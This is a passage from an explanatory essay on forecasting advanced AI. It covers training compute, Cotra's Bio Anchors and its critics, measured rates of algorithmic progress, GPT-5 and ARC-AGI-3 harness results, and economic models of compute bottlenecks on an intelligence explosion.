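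### How training finds a program

A neural network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce its errors. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Gradient descent needs far less computation per step than trial and error. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Altering one parameter at a time would mean running the network 175 billion times to learn which way to move them all. Gradient descent gives the same information with about as much computation as three runs. This is how training largely avoids the combinatorial explosion that makes a random search through programs impractical.

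Besides computing power and a learning method, training needs a large stock of examples and a goal that a computer can score. Gradient descent works well for predicting the next word of a document, because the internet contains trillions of words and the actual next word is the right answer. Running a company is hard to learn this way, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and nobody can replay the decision a billion times.

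### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found the study of how machines learn from rewards, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that throughout the history of AI, general methods that make use of more computation have always ended up beating methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, and over a single project they nearly do, so adding knowledge by hand improves results sooner. Over a slightly longer period, computers become far more powerful, and programs full of hand-built knowledge are often poorly suited to using the extra power.

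Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs modelled on human understanding, and Go, where the same thing happened twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that looked for edges or cylinders. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

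These examples all have a clear score and are easy to practice repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence about work that has no clear score or is hard to practice. Chess is also a mixed case, because people supplied much of the formula Deep Blue used to judge positions.

Samuel Albanie, who works on testing AI models, called Sutton's rule "The Compute Theory of Everything" in *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) and found it already fully formed in Moravec's 1976 essay. He came to the rule through his own work at Oxford, where he had spent months designing specialised vision networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation beat them. He now thinks Moravec was right to tie AI performance to researchers' access to faster hardware. He expects no plateau, since much larger computing clusters are on order.

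Albanie's story is good evidence about vision, and Moravec deserves credit for insisting that computing power mattered when many of his colleagues dismissed it. But Albanie leaves out Moravec's failed forecast for 1986. Moravec was also estimating how fast a machine must be to run a mind, rather than how much computation it takes to train one. In 1998 he put the brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second. A computer that fast would need about 32 years to perform the roughly 10²³ operations that went into training GPT-3, so researchers who waited for one brain's worth of hardware would have had far too little to train it.

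### Why scaling did not work earlier

Researchers in the 1990s could not have built modern AI just by buying more computers. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how customers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. The team had little reason to train one much larger model, as an engineer might today, because at the time making a network wider helped little and making it deeper usually failed.

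Deep networks failed partly because the correction to each layer has to pass back through all the layers above it. If twelve layers each halve the correction, the layer below them receives about a four-thousandth of it and hardly learns. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a way to start such networks from better initial values. People could turn much more computing power into much better results only after further improvements, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models.

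Sutton's own account allows for this, since he writes both that computing power became available and that researchers found a means to use it. His rule is therefore compatible with McCarthy's complaint that the field lacked ideas, and it identifies which ideas were worth having. Some people doubt that researchers have found all of these ideas yet. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post about Albanie's letter, accepts that enough computing power is necessary but argues that language models are too limited in design for more computing power to solve every problem. It argues that intelligence needs both pattern recognition and step-by-step symbolic reasoning, and offers AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through moves, as a model of how to join them.

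### Cotra's anchors

If training can find the program, a forecaster needs to know how much training a human-level program would take. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate this in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). People usually call the report Bio Anchors because she based her estimates on quantities from biology. She asked people not to share her conclusions widely because many of the numbers were still changing, but the draft soon became the standard starting point for debates about when advanced AI would arrive.

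She wanted to know when an AI project might be able to afford to train a "transformative model". The research institute Epoch AI, in its summary of her work, explains this as a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and then when someone could pay for that much compute.

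Three of Cotra's anchors start from the brain's speed. She took Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten (2022), she based the tenfold increase on comparisons of engineered devices with evolved ones, and of AI models with animals, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player with a honeybee. At about ten operations a second per parameter, a network running at that speed would have 10¹⁵ parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.

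She then used scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, to estimate how much data a network of that size needs. From this she calculated that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the *horizon* in seconds. The horizon is how long it takes to find out whether a change made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for founding companies.

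Even with a horizon of one second, 10³⁰ FLOP corresponds to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about three million years, at 10¹⁶ operations for each second. Cotra was assuming that a machine would need about 100,000 times as much experience as a person gets by age 32. Nobody knew the right horizon, and she considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

Her other anchors use biology more directly. For the evolution anchor, she supposed that engineers might have to repeat the whole process that produced the human brain. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any moment, and she assumed 10⁵ FLOP/s for each, which is about right for a tiny nematode worm. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nematodes are so numerous that larger animals hardly affect the total.

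The genome anchor is based on a model that has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and that would have to learn over a very long horizon. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, and engineers might do something similar. It is the strangest of the anchors, because most genes serve other purposes and, as Alexander points out, a Japanese flower called the canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. Engineers would also have to grow each candidate into a working brain before they could test it.

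The table gives the median for each anchor, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
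| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20 or 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(Epoch AI and Alexander give the weights for the short and long horizons the opposite way round.) Cotra reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

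### From operations to a date

To turn training compute into a date, Cotra made three assumptions. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed. The largest amount anyone would spend on a training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

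Suppose a transformative model needed exactly 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. A dollar then bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone could pay. The next table shows how quickly that gap closes under her assumptions, with better algorithms also halving the compute needed every two and a half years.

| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest amount anyone would spend |
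|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $153 billion | $181 billion |

The run becomes affordable just before 2040. A requirement a thousand times higher would delay this to about 2050, when spending would already have reached its cap. Cotra repeated this calculation across the full range of each anchor and took a weighted average of the results. She got a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

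She thought this forecast overstated the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle might intervene. She also thought it understated the chance of a later one, because by then researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up the methods of 2020.

Alexander tested how much the forecast depended on her assumptions by shifting the weights, cutting the spending cap to a tenth, lowering economic growth, slowing the fall in prices and speeding up progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so the forecast's apparent robustness doesn't show how sensitive it was to any single assumption.

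### A lifetime's worth of training

The human-lifetime anchor is the only one that AI developers have already passed, at least in its simplest form. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty lifetimes' worth, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams, but it lost track of long tasks and could not do the work of a capable employee without constant help.

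This refutes the most literal version of the anchor, which holds that a lifetime's worth of operations is enough to produce a human-level mind with the methods of the early 2020s. Cotra had not believed that version. She adjusted the figure upwards because engineered products are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because a figure near 10²⁴ implied that systems like DeepMind's StarCraft player already had a fair chance of being transformative. Her adjusted median of 10²⁸ operations is 500 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

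The result also doesn't settle how much computation the brain does. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training used. We also can't conclude that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little in principle, since people presumably learn with about that much. But people are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a model starts from random numbers, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to replace what evolution provided.

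People also learn from far less data than large language models do. Someone reading three or four words a second, day and night, for 32 years would get through about 3.5 billion words, while the largest models train on trillions. The comparison isn't exact, because people also get plenty of information from sight, touch and conversation that a text-only model lacks. Still, it suggests that human learning relies on something current training methods lack. If researchers found it, the computing power needed for training could drop by a large factor without any new chips.

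### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They can learn from the human brain how much computing power evolution's design uses, but people will build a different design.

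Yudkowsky illustrated this with the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would infer that AI must also run on 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. We can see that the inference is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought brains and AI programs differ just as much in how they use computation, and that comparing them on computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about either.

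In his 2022 post, Alexander added his own comparison, to a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space, notices that the moon already does, and calculates when ships will be as big as the moon. The calculation starts with a 200-metre ship in 1858, assumes that size doubles every 18 years, and uses a figure for the moon's size that Alexander admits is ten times too small. The result is 2052, the same year as Cotra's median.

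These analogies show that a biological quantity can be irrelevant to a forecast, but they don't show that computation is as irrelevant as wattage or size. The energy a computer needs for one operation has fallen enormously without changing what the operation accomplishes. The number of operations is more closely related to the difficulty of the task, and with a fixed learning method, more operations reliably give better results. Making a ship bigger doesn't bring it closer to the moon, but language models improved steadily as developers scaled them up. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against the particular numbers, because estimating a network's operations from a brain's requires guesses about efficiency, horizon and data.

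He also argued that Cotra treated progress in algorithms as too smooth. If better methods only halved the computation needed every two to three years, researchers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match anything deep learning achieved by 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He thought this plainly false, because new methods had done things that the old ones could not have done with any affordable amount of computing. He expected this to happen again.

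Yudkowsky concluded that the forecast was probably too late. When people know almost nothing about how to build a mind, their only route may be to rerun evolution, which would take an enormous amount of computation. As they learn more, the computation required falls towards the amount needed to train or run a single brain, and possibly below it. Gradient descent had already achieved much of that reduction, and thirty years would leave plenty of time for more. He also noted that forecasters often place AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra had. This is a reason to be suspicious of her forecast, though it doesn't show which of her assumptions was wrong.

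He suspected that scaling up the exact GPT design would stop bringing gains not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. By 2026 the leading models could do far more than GPT-4, so his guess looks too pessimistic about deep learning in general. But developers had also changed the method, training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason at length before replying. Nobody has run the narrow experiment he described, which was to scale up the GPT design alone.

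### Replies to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had presented Cotra's work to general readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. He replied to Yudkowsky that a big difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. He saw the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound, and pointed out that even this bound gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI within the century. He had also argued on Cold Takes that some conclusions need few assumptions, such as that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so.

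Karnofsky's reply works if Cotra's 10⁴¹ is really an upper bound. But that figure covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems, not the world they evolved in, with its weather, food and predators. Engineers who tried to repeat evolution would have to simulate enough of that world to reward intelligence, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing power in a comment that Alexander quotes. He observed that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Better hardware also led to much of the progress in software, because researchers with faster machines can run more experiments and are drawn to methods that suit those machines. A forecaster who can measure only a few inputs should therefore pay most attention to computing power, because it has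 changed the most.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked how this could be true when no plausible amount of extra computing power would let ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from more computing power only within a certain range. Within an old method's range, a new method may be only modestly better. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. On this view, researchers tend to find a suitable algorithm soon after they get the hardware for it, so the pace of progress still depends on hardware.

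Paul Christiano tested the idea on chess by asking what it would have taken to win the 1995 computer world championship. A team with modern algorithms could have won using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while a team with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware mattered much more. But software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly make use of more computing power.

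For a level of play that people had already reached, twenty years of better software helped as much as making chips 50 times faster, which would take about eight and a half years if speed doubled every eighteen months. Cotra modelled progress in roughly this way. But the new algorithms were indispensable for reaching a level that nobody had reached before, as Yudkowsky said. Nobody had reached human-level AI in 2020, so Cotra's smooth halving time probably left out some of what better algorithms would do.

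### What held and what failed

In early 2026, Alexander checked several of Cotra's assumptions against the data then available in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison John Crox had published the year before. Crox had examined Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Davidson's median forecast was 2043.

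The comparison uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A figure of 3 means the quantity triples every year. One number in the table, the forecast growth in training compute, is implied by Alexander's text but not stated there.

| | Forecast growth per year | Growth per year according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
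| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive given that in 2020 few people expected anyone to spend billions of dollars on data centres for AI. They ignored the lengthening of training runs. Their serious mistake was to assume that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was 200 per cent.

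Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. At the forecast rate, that takes 22 years. Correcting only the growth in training compute shortens this to 18 years, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens it to 13, and correcting both shortens it to just under 12. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

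Cotra had warned that this was the part of her model she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a broad, unfamiliar task than on a narrow one with a clear score. At the rate Alexander reports, the halving time is less than eight months, so even the study's original figure would have been twice as long as it should have been. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where researchers have already used up the simple improvements.

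Some critics had seen this weakness in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly criticized Cotra's reliance on Moore's law, but also noted in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for halving times instead of ranges. A range wide enough to include the actual rate would have given early dates much more weight. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, but on Alexander's reading, the new paradigm he expected has not yet appeared. Instead, deep learning improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

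Alexander is less convincing about the anchors themselves. He rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds because AI models can already complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon measures how long a model takes to get feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can complete afterwards. Language models get much of their training from predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate. If this training helps them complete tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence for the short horizon.

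The total is also untested, because nobody can know how much training compute a transformative model needs until one has been trained. The revised date of 2030 is therefore only a forecast. Alexander remarks that it fits the current mood among people who follow AI, but they have seen the same trends that went into the calculation. The faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. At growth of 10.7 times a year, a thousandfold error in the training requirement moves the date by less than three years, compared with more than five years at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected.

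Cotra had changed her mind well before this review. Her 2020 model had given about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of around 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, she reported that she had moved her own median to 2040.

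## What compute does and does not buy: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Cotra's forecast treated a model's capability as depending mainly on the compute used in its training run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits that view badly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each previous generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

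### A better model from a smaller training run

GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was therefore slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

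The explanation is how OpenAI divided compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model useful. Until 2024 most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and extra post-training suddenly brought large gains. Epoch AI estimates that these methods give the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer can cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model. Epoch AI offers this as a rough figure because the data are limited and the saving varies between tests.

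OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competitive pressure left OpenAI without enough time or computers to run the necessary experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

This is good evidence against predicting a model's ability from the size of its final training run alone, but weaker evidence against Moravec, who tied progress to the computers that researchers can use. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that in 2024 most of OpenAI's computers were running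 experiments rather than training its products.

GPT-5's score of 2.65 is for a setting in which it reasons at length before it answers, so the extra inference compute it uses for each question offsets part of the saving in training compute.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training started from a small base, and developers could perhaps scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and tripling it again would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

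### How fast methods improve

Forecasters need to know how often such savings occur. They usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute each year's methods need to reach a fixed level of ability. For a while the estimates agreed quite well. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three, all between three- and fourfold a year, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two new estimates in December 2025 were higher and much less certain.

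Ho and colleagues began with a problem that affects all long-run comparisons of AI. A test that is hard enough for today's models is impossible for older ones, and a test that suits the older ones is trivial today. They therefore assumed that each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models had taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer could find the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models.

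To separate better methods from bigger computers, they then assumed

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method. Finding k requires models that differ in size but share a recipe. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who stuck to the old methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute to get the same improvement.

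But the estimate depends heavily on the model family. The second LLaMA series gives a factor of 4 and the third gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third series, whose models gained unusually little from extra compute, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of ability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most is 60-fold.

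| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time to save a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's earlier study of 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.7 years |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Ho's earlier study, published in 2024, covered only pre-training and ended before reasoning models appeared. MIRI's period includes reasoning models, which brought a roughly tenfold saving in compute within about a year.

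MIRI also measured *catch-up* progress, which is how much less compute a developer now needs to match what another developer did before. It tends to be faster than progress at the frontier because the followers already know that the result is possible. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the estimate too high because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and because newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author accepted the point about tuning. On reasoning, he replied that he meant to measure better ways of training, though he allowed that the comparison might be unfair if the newer models just use more compute when they answer. He guessed a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

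The name may also be wrong, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the saving may come from better training data. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A takeoff forecast that needs the rate to be 6 rather than 3 therefore deserves little trust.

### Savings that only large computers get

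Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because they didn't have the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from the 2024 study's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

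First they trained small models and removed one modern improvement at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but because the improvements partly overlap, all of them together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. Estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a few other changes brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

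They found most of it by changing the size of the models. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The transformer then replaced it. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, which requires larger models. The researchers extended the two trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and calculated that the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A discovery about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in large runs.

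In total they account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 11.7 doublings, of which 10.4 come from these two changes. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law with a doubling every two years. Someone who trained only small models throughout the period would therefore have seen little of the total gain.

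The study extrapolates far beyond its data. Its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the compute budgets of 2023 were roughly a million times larger than its smallest runs. Few people have tried to scale up an LSTM carefully, so a better-tuned one might have kept pace for longer. The study also leaves out everything since 2023, including reasoning. But its main result held when the gap between the two trends was made a quarter larger or smaller.

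This supports part of what Moravec believed. In the argument over Cotra's report, Mark Xu suggested that an algorithm works well only within a certain range of computing power, and the transformer is now a measured example. A researcher who invented the transformer in 1998 and tried it on the computers of the day might have found it only modestly better than the alternatives and dropped it.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers of one fixed design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs trained with the same compute appears to rise by 63 per cent a year, because the gap widens with size. Relative to simpler transformers, they stay exactly twice as efficient, so this baseline shows no progress.

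*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a fixed supply of chips could limit the gains from better software. Suppose capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A beyond 100 adds nothing. Nobody thinks the real relationship is so abrupt, but an AI that could only improve software might run into a more gradual version of the same limit.

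### One model, two scores

The software around a model can change what it achieves even after training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. A model can't play them directly, so a program called a harness shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between turns.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the ARC-AGI-3 test in September 2026 with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives a score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories to fit its context window. Both runs used the same model,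 and therefore the same training compute.

Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter, because it could remember how a game worked instead of working it out again.

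TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, about eight times Sol's score, without any change to the memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that, by the company's own measurement, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled its results, with Sol as the example. Tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent would still give only about 23 per cent.

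These results add a third term to the comparison of operations with abilities. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency describe how a developer makes a model, but a forecaster who knew both exactly for Astra still could not have said whether it would score 63 or 100.

### When more researchers share the same computers

The early growth models also assumed that progress speeds up in proportion once AIs do the research. But AI researchers share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips for 50 large experiments a month, hiring a thousand more researchers won't let it run more of them, though they might choose the 50 more wisely or learn the same things from smaller experiments.

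Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which says how easily one input can take the place of another. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. A common formula for total research effort is

effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L). With K still at 1 and ten times the labour, effort is 2/(1 + 0.1), or about 1.8. A thousand times the labour raises it to just under 2, which is the limit however much labour is added. The next table gives the result for four values of σ.

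| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, and the scarcer one limits how much effort can grow. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit even if the number of chips stays fixed.

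Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, and show that the conditions for explosive growth depend on σ. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when returns to research outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, the same condition as in the earlier equations. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would have set off an explosion by itself. They find that implausible, and no human team has set off such an explosion so far.

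### The same records, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek behaved as the prices of labour and computing changed between 2014 and 2024. One calculation gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The other gave −0.10, which makes no sense in this model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two inputs can't replace each other at all.

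Both calculations start from the fact that companies were spending a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on people. The first measures computing in operations. Operations became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards them, as buyers do when a cheaper product can replace a more expensive one. The second measures computing in experiments nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as the operations in it became cheaper. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something whose relative price is rising, they probably can't do without it.

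If, for example, the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the leading models become a hundred times larger, a full-sized experiment becomes ten times more expensive. The disagreement is over whether researchers need full-sized experiments, which company accounts can't show.

The data are limited to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

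Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10. The two figures are based on different definitions of training, and an error in the ratio does not affect the estimate as long as the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

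People who doubt that compute will be a bottleneck can point to small experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many trials. A fixed reduction in the size of experiments doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments could keep rising on the same hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because some of the most valuable changes look modest in small models. Others might look harmful, so a researcher who relied on small trials could reject an advance as important as the transformer.

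Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves out the shortage of chips to focus on when AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, research consists of many necessary tasks, some of which people still have to do. Better technology gets more work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If human-only tasks take up a fifth of a project's time and can't overlap with the rest, even infinitely fast AIs can finish the project at most five times faster. Reducing that fifth to a fiftieth raises the limit to fifty times.

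### Is the loop strong enough yet?

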